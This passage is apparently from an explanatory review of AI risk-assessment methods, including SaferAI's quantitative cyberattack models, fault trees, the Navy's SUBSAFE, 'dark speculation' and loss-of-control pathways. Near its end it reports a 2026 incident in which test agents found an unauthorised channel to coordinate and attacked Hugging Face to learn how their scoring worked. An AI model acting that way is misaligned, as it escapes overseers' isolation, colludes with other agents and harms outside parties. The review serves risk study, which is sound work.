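How much an AI system speeds up an attack depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose an attack needs 2 days of research, 60 days of technical work and 3 days to carry out. Halving the research time saves one day out of 65, while halving the technical work saves 30. Scores on a test that measures only research ability could therefore improve dramatically even if the improvement hardly shortens the attack.

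Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. They concluded that existing tests focused too much on exploitation and too little on stages such as evasion, where AI already showed promise. The scores are now out of date because far more capable models have replaced this one.

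The more lasting contribution is linking test results to defences. Evidence that AI has made a particular stage of an attack cheaper shows a company what to protect, whereas a high score on a hacking puzzle does not. Rodriguez and colleagues still relied on judgments about likelihood. They chose the seven types of attack partly by how common they were and how likely AI was to help with them, and they acknowledge that estimates of attackers' costs are subjective.

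### Tracing a path to catastrophe

There are few incidents of larger harms to study. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that people usually describe AI catastrophes without explaining how the world would get from today's systems to disaster. Chin examines six commonly discussed risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

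For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin intends the flowcharts to help find safeguards at particular steps, not to measure risk.

Chin also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether the AI system causes it by succeeding or by failing at a task, and whether the path is a simple chain or involves feedback. The classification suggests safeguards that apply to more than one scenario. For example, Chin recommends analyzing the causes of past AI incidents to address accidental harms, and measures such as checking customers' identities to address deliberate ones. One example for each risk cannot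 show which paths are most important, but critics can dispute specific steps in it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. On a typical path to catastrophe, an AI system causes serious harm or helps someone else cause it. The harm spreads, and people fail to stop it and then fail to survive or recover. People could also lose their influence gradually, by handing decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

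Each transition needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI system can behave dangerously does not show that the damage would spread across the world, and even a global disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying factors such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access to outside tools into one risk score. A zero for any factor would make the score zero, yet a system with no direct access to the outside world can still cause harm if people act on its advice.

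They decline to give a probability of extinction because they see no sound way to get one from this analysis. Nobody can observe extinction in an experiment, and a society that has not recovered after ten years may still recover. Results from current AI systems may not apply to more capable ones. The paths can also overlap and influence one another, and nobody has the data to combine their probabilities into a calibrated total.

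They do set out how such a total would have to add up:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if C occurs. The last term covers gradual loss of influence, which an estimate based only on sudden disasters would omit.

They warn against using Q alone to judge a safeguard. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 equally likely futures contain such a catastrophe, and that 2 of the 10 end in permanent loss and the other 8 are recoverable, so Q is 80%. A safeguard prevents seven of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones, leaving one of each. This halves the number of futures in which a catastrophe ends in permanent loss, yet Q falls to 50%, which looks like a setback.

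Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower quantities instead, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover from a specified disruption. These are also probabilities, so the disagreement with people who estimate likelihoods first is partly about order. Sienicki and Sienicki want evidence on each of these steps before anyone claims to know the overall likelihood, but their paper is conceptual and reports no such measurements.

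### Submarines certified without probabilities

The US Navy's SUBSAFE is the best-known safety program that keeps probability estimates out of certification. Before 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard, and the Navy created SUBSAFE in response.

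As Leveson describes it, SUBSAFE aims only to keep the hull watertight and make sure that a submarine can recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. An inspector can examine a weld or check the record of the material in a valve. The Navy does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because people usually cannot verify them.

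By 2011, when Leveson published her account, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under the program. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost at least sixteen submarines in the program's 48 years, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. But the Navy also changed its designs, maintenance and training, and the record isn't enough to determine how much excluding probabilities contributed.

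The exclusion also applies only to certification. Touzet and colleagues count submarine operations among the industries that combine fixed requirements with probabilistic assessments. The Navy also had to decide that flooding deserved a special program before inspectors could ask for evidence about welds and valves, and it made that decision after losing a crew. AI developers have less experience to help them decide which hazards deserve such a program, and they have no equivalent of a weld inspection for most of what an AI model might do.

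### How much does a pathway matter?

The main objection to mechanism-first analysis is that a plausible pathway may be too unlikely to matter. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. An organization with a limited budget has to choose between safeguards, and a diagram can make a remote possibility look as important as a likely one.

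The nursery's fault tree has this problem. Suppose the sensor sticks on one weekend in 10,000, the pump jams on one in 20, and the gardener misses one message in five. The pump and the gardener then fail together on about one weekend in 100, a hundred times as often as the sensor sticks. The sensor still looks like the worst weakness in the tree because it causes the harm by itself when it sticks.

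Counting pathways is no better. If the owner gives the alarm its own sensor, the number of minimal cut sets rises from three to six, but the nursery is safer because each set now requires two failures.

Mechanistic methods provide a partial answer. The owner needs no numbers to justify a cheap remedy such as a second sensor, as at level 0 of Paté-Cornell's scale. She also doesn't need to rank the known pathways if one safeguard interrupts all of them. For example, paying someone to inspect the whole bench each day would deal with a stuck sensor, a jammed pump and problems from watering by hand. But if the seedlings are worth $2,000, the consultant's 0.5% implies an average loss of $10 a weekend, far less than the inspector's wages. The owner needs at least a rough likelihood to see that the inspections are not worth the money.

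Mylius suggests matching the effort to the severity of the possible loss. He defends judgment without numbers because data about frontier AI are sparse and quantitative methods can break down for unprecedented events. Matching effort to severity is reasonable when one loss is clearly much worse than the others. It helps less when several routes lead to the same catastrophe, because their severity is equal and the analyst still has to decide which one to block first.

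## The case for putting probabilities on a causal model

The owner of the nursery needed to know how her seedlings could die and roughly how often that would happen. Some researchers think analysts should answer both questions with one model, by tracing the steps that lead to a harm and estimating a probability or quantity for each.

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, is one of the main proponents of putting probabilities on a causal model. Its researchers argue that scenarios and estimates should be combined, because estimates alone miss parts of the risk and scenarios alone can't support trade-offs. They also object to the usual practice of AI companies, which test what an AI model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a set level of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025)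 points out that nobody measures the risk itself under this system. A company therefore can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough.

### From a scenario to its parameters

SaferAI describes its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, with cyberattacks as the main example. Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They rate attackers from level 1, for amateurs, to level 5, for the most capable states. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers chose nine, favoring those that were realistic and historically common, and in which they expected AI to help the attackers.

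They then break each scenario into four main parameters:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the fraud example, the 1,000 attempts might come from 50 criminals who make 20 attempts each. AI could attract new criminals or let the existing ones make more attempts, and the experts can judge these effects separately.

Modelers usually need to break down the chance of success further. SaferAI uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' activities into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. SaferAI includes a category in its model only if failure there would end the attack.

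Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But broader questions let experts consider methods that the modeller left out, as with the direct questions about worms. When the steps are narrow, experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, and the combined estimate then doesn't describe a coherent attack. SaferAI therefore keeps the steps broad when attackers' methods are mostly unknown, as with state hackers.

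Next, analysts estimate a baseline, which is the value of each parameter when attackers get no significant help from AI. They use incident data, past cases and expert review. The data are poor, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests he was reading carefully, but the check covered only one reviewer and doesn't establish that the other nine values were right.

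To estimate the effect of AI, analysts choose an indicator for each parameter, a measurable property of an AI model that bears on the parameter's value. SaferAI uses benchmark scores because they are cheap to obtain for each new model. Uplift studies would be more direct, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.

Experts then link the indicator to the parameter, using the IDEA protocol and about five benchmark tasks, as in the earlier study of malware development. For the fraud, they might put the chance that an employee believes the voice at 0.20 if the clone passes only an easy listening test, and at 0.60 if it passes the hardest one. With these answers, analysts can look up an estimate for a new AI model without consulting the experts again.

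### Replacing single values with ranges

The last step is to combine the estimates. The original fraud calculation used a single value for each chance. Suppose the analyst is unsure about all three, and for each one considers a low, a middle and a high value equally likely:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call reaches an employee who can make payments | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
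| The employee believes the voice | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The payment goes out before anyone stops it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value at random from each row and calculates the expected yearly loss, still assuming 1,000 attempts and $50,000 per success. If it picks 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, the loss is $450,000. If it then picks 0.05, 0.35 and 0.70, the loss is $612,500. The computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.

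This example has only 27 combinations, so we can calculate the exact answer. The expected loss ranges from $37,500 to about $1.8 million. The average is still $500,000, but the median is $350,000, because a few combinations with high values in every row pull the average up. The expected loss is above $1 million in four of the 27 combinations, or about 15%. A model with ten such parameters would have 59,049 combinations. SaferAI's parameters can take any value within a range, so its analysts can't list every combination and must sample instead.

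The 15% is the chance that the average yearly loss exceeds $1 million, given what the analyst knows. It is not the chance of losing that much next year, which also depends on luck. SaferAI's simulations likewise cover uncertainty about the parameters but not chance variation from year to year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that this probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses matter most, and recommends modelling those losses separately.

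SaferAI takes all the values in each draw from the same expert. Someone who thinks AI helps criminals a great deal will tend to give high values throughout. If each draw mixed values from different experts, their optimism and pessimism would partly cancel out, and the results would look more certain than they should.

### What a Bayesian network does

The simulation above treats the three chances as unrelated. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws each uncertain quantity as a node, with arrows to the quantities it influences. Each node has a probability table or distribution that depends on the nodes pointing to it.

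Suppose the criminals all use either an older voice clone or a newer one, and the analyst thinks the two are equally likely. The quality of the clone affects both how often they try and how often employees believe them:

| | Older clone | Newer clone |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the employee believes the voice | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Expected yearly loss | $500,000 | $3 million |

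The other two chances stay at 0.10 and 0.50. The overall expected loss is $1.75 million, halfway between the two totals. An analyst who ignored the link between more attempts and more convincing voices would use the averages, 1,500 attempts and a 0.40 chance of belief, and get only $1.5 million.

The network can also take in new evidence. Suppose a call reaches an employee and he believes the voice. This is three times as likely if the criminals are using the newer clone, so the probability that they are rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected loss rises to about $2.4 million.

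This method allows more complex networks than the ones SaferAI uses. In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the parameters. As in the fraud example, the probability of each attack step is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and the analyst multiplies these probabilities.

Where attackers can try several methods for one step, the network combines the methods' probabilities of success. If phone calls have a 0.10 chance of reaching the right employee and emails have an independent 0.05 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.10 + 0.05 − (0.10 × 0.05), or 0.145. A different rule applies where choosing one method rules out the others.

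### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published the first results for the nine scenarios. They measured harm in dollars and compared the baseline with the best AI available in late 2025 and with a hypothetical AI model that solves every task in the benchmarks they used. The table gives the direction of change from the baseline to late-2025 AI.

| Attacker level | Scenario | Expected yearly harm |
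|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Rises the most |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Rises |
| 2 | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals | Rises |
| 3 | Flooding a target's systems until they stop working | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rises |
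| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage by a highly capable state | Falls |

They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles from the malware study. In BountyBench, an AI model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. The best late-2025 scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

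The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. In each of two rounds, each expert estimated ten parameters for five benchmark tasks, or 50 estimates in all, and gave ranges and reasons. Superforecasters ran the discussion. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The same model had achieved the late-2025 score on Cybench, so it was partly estimating how useful AI like itself is.

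### What changed, and why

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further with AI that could solve every benchmark task. These increases are weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help.

The large increase for phishing also warrants caution. The AI estimators reasoned that current models can write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate depends little on the scores and mostly reflects what the estimators already assumed about AI.

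In the two scenarios where harm fell, the AI estimators gave an actual reason, which was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think the way the estimators expressed uncertainty also contributed. The researchers calculated the average of a quantity such as a ransom from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b of a fitted curve:

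average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline curve for a ransom has a low of $0.5 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a high of $13.5 million. The average is $3 million. An AI estimator then raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the range to $0.8–2.2 million. The average falls to $1.3 million, even though the estimate of the typical ransom has gone up.

The researchers used Shapley values, a method of dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find out which parameters drove the changes. Because the parameters multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. For example, if the number of attackers doubles and the chance of success quadruples, harm rises eightfold. That is three doublings, one from the number of attackers and two from the chance of success, so the first gets a third of the credit and the second gets two-thirds.

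None of the four main parameters was the most influential in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most influential, because the AI estimators predicted that attackers would face a greater risk of arrest and lack the infrastructure for many more attempts. Getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage were among the most influential attack steps, but this varied between scenarios.

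The researchers also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

### How far apart the estimates were

In nearly every scenario, the range of results widened as AI became more capable. The human experts' estimates were particularly skewed. A few very high values pulled their average above three-quarters of the simulated results.

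The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Some answers were also hard to explain. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for every benchmark task, however difficult. The four main parameters contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better data on one of them would still leave much of that uncertainty.

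The AI estimators' probabilities were close to the human ones, differing by 6% on average and at most 15%. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. For the small-company scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the AI estimators'. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the other eight models probably underestimate the effect of AI.

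The AI estimators also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because five roles played by one AI model are less varied than nine people. For some parameters, the AI estimators gave a lower value for a harder task than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve both.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions without further validation, but think the numbers can help with comparisons and judging the direction of change. Comparisons between parameters within the small-company model seem reasonable, since human experts supplied the estimates. The direction of change is less reliable in the other models, because a narrower range can turn a rise into a fall.

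The late-2025 results no longer describe the best AI models. In principle, an analyst can update the estimate by entering a newer model's scores, but once AI models solve every task in both benchmarks, further progress won't change the estimate. SaferAI's researchers think relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They are working on adding other evidence, including attacks on realistic practice networks and records of real incidents.

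### Broader coverage with rougher numbers

SaferAI models a few scenarios in detail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead try to cover many kinds of harm with less precision. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors start with the AI system rather than a list of known attacks. They examine its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level for that system, and hold the rest fixed. For a voice-cloning system, they might ask what new harms would become possible if its imitations were as good as they could plausibly get but its access to phone lines stayed the same.

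Like Chin, Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish between harms that occur when an AI system succeeds, as when a cloned voice persuades an employee, and harms that occur when it fails, as when it leaves seedlings dry. They expect the larger harms to come from success, and standard tests of accuracy and reliability are less likely to catch these harms.

For each hazard, assessors trace pathways forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm, including ways in which the harm could spread or grow as it moves through society. They then place it in a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band for likelihood. Each band is wide, because the researchers doubt that anyone can justify precise probabilities for events without precedent. A table combines the two bands into one of ten risk levels. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, assessors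 estimate the likelihood with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

If an assessor puts the three factors in a causal model at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.04. A colleague who puts the last factor at 0.05 gets 0.02. Both results fall in a band from 1% to 10%, so the two agree on the answer that matters and don't have to argue over a difference that neither could defend.

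The same feature makes the bands less useful for choosing safeguards. A safeguard that halves the risk from 0.04 to 0.02 appears to achieve nothing, because both values fall in the same band. The last factor also covers every step between misuse and harm, so the formula cannot show which step to block. The formula doesn't fit accidents such as the dry seedlings, where nobody misuses anything, unless the assessor rewords the middle factor.

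SaferAI's researchers also worry that this approach produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Still, it is better suited to deciding which harms to model in detail. SaferAI chose its scenarios partly from historical experience, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that this favors familiar attacks over new ones.

### What the diagram adds

A causal diagram can show where a risk is changing. In the human experts' estimates for the small-company scenario, attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher permissions than at moving between machines. With late-2025 AI, moving between machines became the greater obstacle. A company that saw only the total risk would know that it had risen, but not that a different stage was now harder for attackers.

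The diagram also produces predictions that outsiders can check. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each attacker will launch many more ransomware attacks of a particular kind once AI models can solve all of BountyBench. The researchers expect an increase of that size to show up in security companies' data. If it doesn't, analysts will know which part of the model to re-examine.

SaferAI's researchers don't know whether the diagram also makes the total more accurate, because errors in combining the answers may cancel out the advantage of asking narrow questions. They would like to ask experts to estimate the total directly as well and compare the results, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

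### If the diagram is wrong

A simulation can only vary the numbers in the diagram. Suppose employees release payments because the request looks routine, whether or not they believe the voice. Then belief is not a necessary step, and the analyst should not have multiplied by its probability. With the middle values for the other steps, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × $50,000, or $2.5 million. That is more than any of the 27 combinations produced, and running more draws would not have revealed the error.

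The mistake also misdirects spending. According to the diagram, training that halves the chance of an employee believing the voice would save $250,000 a year. If belief does not affect whether the payment goes out, the training saves nothing. A structural error can therefore undermine the choice of safeguards, which is where a causal model has the clearest advantage over a bare total.

An analyst who suspects the diagram may be wrong can build a second one and weight the two. If she gives 80% to the original diagram and 20% to the one without the belief step, the expected loss is $900,000. This works only for alternatives she has thought of. A Bayesian network can account for unlisted routes with a "leak", a small chance that the harm occurs without any of the listed causes. The leak's value is a likelihood estimate with no mechanism behind it, so the causal model then relies on the kind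 of number it was supposed to improve on. SaferAI sets the leak to zero for simplicity, while accepting that its models don't include every path.

SaferAI's approach depends on a diagram good enough to justify detailed numbers. Cyberattacks are a favourable case because investigators have studied many of them and broadly agree on the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that the same method should work for loss of control over AI, where analysts can again identify an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

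A SaferAI author has since agreed with a critic that modelling is much less useful for loss of control than for nuclear safety, and said the organization is pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. The critic thought the same was true of cybersecurity, but the author was less sure, because analysts can still construct plausible pathways to harm there, however messy the subject is.

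The method also has less evidence to start from when applied to loss of control. Analysts can estimate how much criminals would spread ransomware without AI, but they have no such baseline for AI systems escaping human control. They also have no long record of past cases to draw the model's steps from. Experts would be guessing at both the diagram and the numbers, but a simulation would show only the uncertainty about the numbers.

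## Can the routes to harm be listed?

In the voice-clone fraud example, the analyst overlooked a second route, in which criminals break into a company's records and replace a supplier's bank details. Suppose this route costs the companies another $2 million a year. The likelihood-based model still gives an expected loss of $500,000, because it leaves out the unlisted route. The safeguard based on the mechanistic analysis is still to call the finance director back, which does nothing about altered bank details. Both approaches depend on the list of routes, and neither shows that a route is missing.

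Some safeguards depend on the list less than others. Suppose the companies' bank holds every first payment to a new account for two days while someone checks who owns it. This would stop the cloned voice, the altered bank details and any other trick that sends money to a new account. The analyst doesn't have to list the tricks, only to be right that stolen money must go to a new account. She would be wrong if a thief already controlled an account that the company pays regularly.

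### Estimating the total without a list

An expert who estimates the total risk directly can allow for routes she cannot name. If she puts the total at 5% and the routes she can think of add up to 3%, the remaining two percentage points are her allowance for everything else. A model built from listed scenarios has no such allowance unless the modeller adds one, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their "other" category.

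The allowance is hard to get right because the expert has little to base it on. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was higher when the question named a failure to control AI than when it covered AI catastrophes in general. Many respondents to the general question had apparently allowed too little for a route they would have taken seriously if someone had named it.

A gap between a direct estimate of the total and a model's result is also ambiguous. Halstead and Righetti's respondents may have given such high totals for worm damage because they were thinking of damage that the model left out, or because they guessed too high. Direct estimates therefore only partly remove the need for a list.

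### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to extend the list of routes to harm. It contrasts AI with new medicines. Regulators who worry that a drug damages the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so they mainly need to find out how likely it is. With frontier AI, analysts cannot yet describe many of the events whose probability they want to know. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

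Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Events move in only one direction, from unimagined to imagined when somebody thinks of them, and to observed if they happen. Their method is meant to help people think of unimagined events before they happen.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson process, disasters arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss over t years is:

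X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of disasters a year and ξ is the average loss per disaster. An analyst who relies on history estimates λ by dividing the number of past disasters by the number of years, T, and ξ by averaging the losses from those disasters.

If no disaster has happened, her estimate of λ is zero. The usual formula for the variance of that estimate, λ/T, also gives zero. She therefore appears to have found, with complete certainty, that there is no risk.

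In dark speculation, one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The team adds the result to the estimate from history, publishes it, and starts on the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues call the total the "process-knowable risk estimate":

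expected yearly loss = λξ for observed events + the sum of λₖξₖ over the imagined events

Suppose there have been no catastrophes, and the team has written five separate scenarios. The underwriters give each one a 0.2% chance per year and a loss of $10 billion. Each scenario adds 0.002 × $10 billion, or $20 million, to the expected annual loss, so together they add $100 million.

| Events | Source of the estimate | Expected yearly loss |
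|---|---|---|
| Observed | Past frequency and average loss | $0 |
| Imagined | The underwriters' judgment | $100 million |
| Unimagined | None | Unknown |

Ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence against the higher figure, because there is about a 90% chance of no disaster in that time if the underwriters are right.

Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who relies on history but sometimes notices an imagined risk anyway. If πₖ is the share of risk k that she picks up, her error compared with the fuller estimate is the sum of:

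(πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

If she notices 30% of each of the five risks, she reports $30 million a year, which is $70 million too low. Organized speculation helps less as she gets better at noticing risks by herself.

This formula measures her distance from the underwriters' estimate, not from the truth. If all five scenarios are impossible, the historical estimate of zero was correct. Carpenter and colleagues allow for imprecise loss estimates, but in that part of the model they assume the errors average out to zero. If the underwriters consistently guess too high, every new scenario makes the total worse. If two scenarios describe the same event in different words, the total will also include it twice.

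It is also hard to assign a probability to a detailed scenario. Carpenter and colleagues take as their precedent a US government terrorism insurance exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the date, time and wind all specified. These details help insurers estimate the loss, but the chance of that exact attack is practically zero. A yearly probability makes sense only if the scenario represents a range of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that range is. The exercise largely avoids this problem because insurers mainly estimate losses, so it is a precedent for that part of the method but not for estimating probabilities.

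### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

Someone who has just written a vivid catastrophe scenario may struggle to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want a separate group of underwriters, who can approach the scenario sceptically.

Suppose a scenario would cause a $1 trillion loss. It adds $10 billion to the expected yearly loss if its writer puts the chance at 1% per year, but only $10 million if an underwriter puts it at 1 in 100,000. The difference could determine whether a regulator delays or bans an AI system.

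The separation helps only if the underwriters judge extreme claims better than the writers do. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could push the total over a regulator's limit by mistake. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute an exaggerated one. The benefits they describe come from a mathematical model, and they have not run a trial. They suggest trying the method as the best way to find out whether it is useful.

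The scenarios could be useful even if the underwriters' numbers are poor. Carpenter and colleagues say that a scenario needs at least one turning point, where a different action would have prevented the harm, to be useful for prevention. For example, a suspicious request to an AI model could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for particular materials. Writing such scenarios is a way of tracing mechanisms.

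### What stays uncounted

The method gives no number for events that nobody has imagined. An analyst who has worked through fifty scenarios may believe that few others remain, and Carpenter and colleagues recognize this danger of overconfidence. Scenario writers may also favor events that resemble past ones, make dramatic stories or belong to their own field. Using several different teams would help, but they could still share blind spots.

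The speculation is also deliberately limited to sudden disasters, so it would miss the gradual loss of human influence that Sienicki and Sienicki include in their formula. The basic model treats disasters as independent, but one newly discovered software flaw could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues think they can modify the model to allow for such links.

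Other structural errors can make an estimate too high. Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about 5%, but a change in the model's structure can alter that estimate even if all six percentages stay the same. If there is a one-in-three chance that researchers find a reliable way to control AI before flawed systems cause serious damage, and his six answers do not already allow for this, the estimate falls to 3.4%. If instead humanity could also lose power by a separate, gradual route with a 5% chance of its own, the chance of at least one of the two rises to about 10%.

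The models of AI misuse published by Righetti, Halstead and Righetti, and SaferAI all leave out some routes to harm. A model's total is a lower bound only if any overestimates for the routes it includes are smaller than the risk from the routes it omits. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop treated the totals from many current methods as lower bounds, which is correct only where this condition holds.

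### Three Mile Island and the fixed list

The nuclear industry has tried both a short, fixed list of accidents and a much longer one. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply a probabilistic approach systematically to complex reactor accidents. It used event trees and fault trees to estimate how likely such accidents were and what damage they would do.

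The trees also changed how analysts found accidents. People choose design-basis accidents one by one, but analysts can use a tree to generate combinations of part failures. A plant with 100 important parts has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. That is too many groups of three for a committee to think through, but an analyst with a correct fault tree can calculate which ones would damage the reactor.

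In the accident at Three Mile Island four years later, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators misled by their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. A test that assumes one large pipe break and one failed safety system can miss an accident that starts small and gets worse because of several mistakes.

Touzet and colleagues say the new probabilistic methods were well suited to modelling an accident like Three Mile Island, which is a weaker claim than saying the 1975 study predicted it. Three Mile Island is good evidence against relying only on a short list of accidents, but it does not show that the longer list was complete or that its probabilities were accurate.

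### Why the list is harder to write for AI

Touzet and colleagues consider a fixed list of design-basis accidents unworkable for advanced AI. People use general-purpose AI models for a huge range of tasks, new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers understand the models poorly, so any list of credible accidents would be incomplete and soon out of date.

Two further objections apply even to accidents on the list. An AI model may find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as loss of control.

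A list of reactor accidents can also be useful without being complete, because a few severe accidents can represent many milder ones. Finding such representative accidents is much harder for AI, and this may be a greater obstacle than the length of the list. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still help with fraud, and passing either test is little evidence of what thousands of copies would do together.

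Fault trees don't fully solve the problem either. An analyst can build one for a reactor because engineers know its parts and how they connect, but an AI model has no comparable components that can be evaluated separately. The analyst can still build a fault tree of the people, computers and safeguards around the model, as Mylius did.

Touzet and colleagues accept that it is difficult to build a complete set of AI risk scenarios, and recommend concentrating on those that contribute most to the risk. That is sensible for scenarios an analyst has already found, but she cannot rank one she has not thought of.

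Unacceptable outcomes are easier to list than the routes to them. The Navy's SUBSAFE program, for example, concentrates on flooding, whatever causes it. A company could similarly decide that its AI agents must never connect to outside computers during a test, without predicting why an agent might try, but it would still need a barrier that works.

### Checking the lists against a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI models. It ran them as agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR,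 which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they assumed the system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the system did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

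Carpenter and colleagues had listed four example classes of AI catastrophe in December 2025: disruption of critical infrastructure, attacks on energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. The incident does not fit any of them. SaferAI's nine scenarios all begin with human attackers, so its models give this kind of incident no weight. But the four classes were only illustrations, and SaferAI was studying misuse, so neither is a fair test of what people could have foreseen. Other work came closer:

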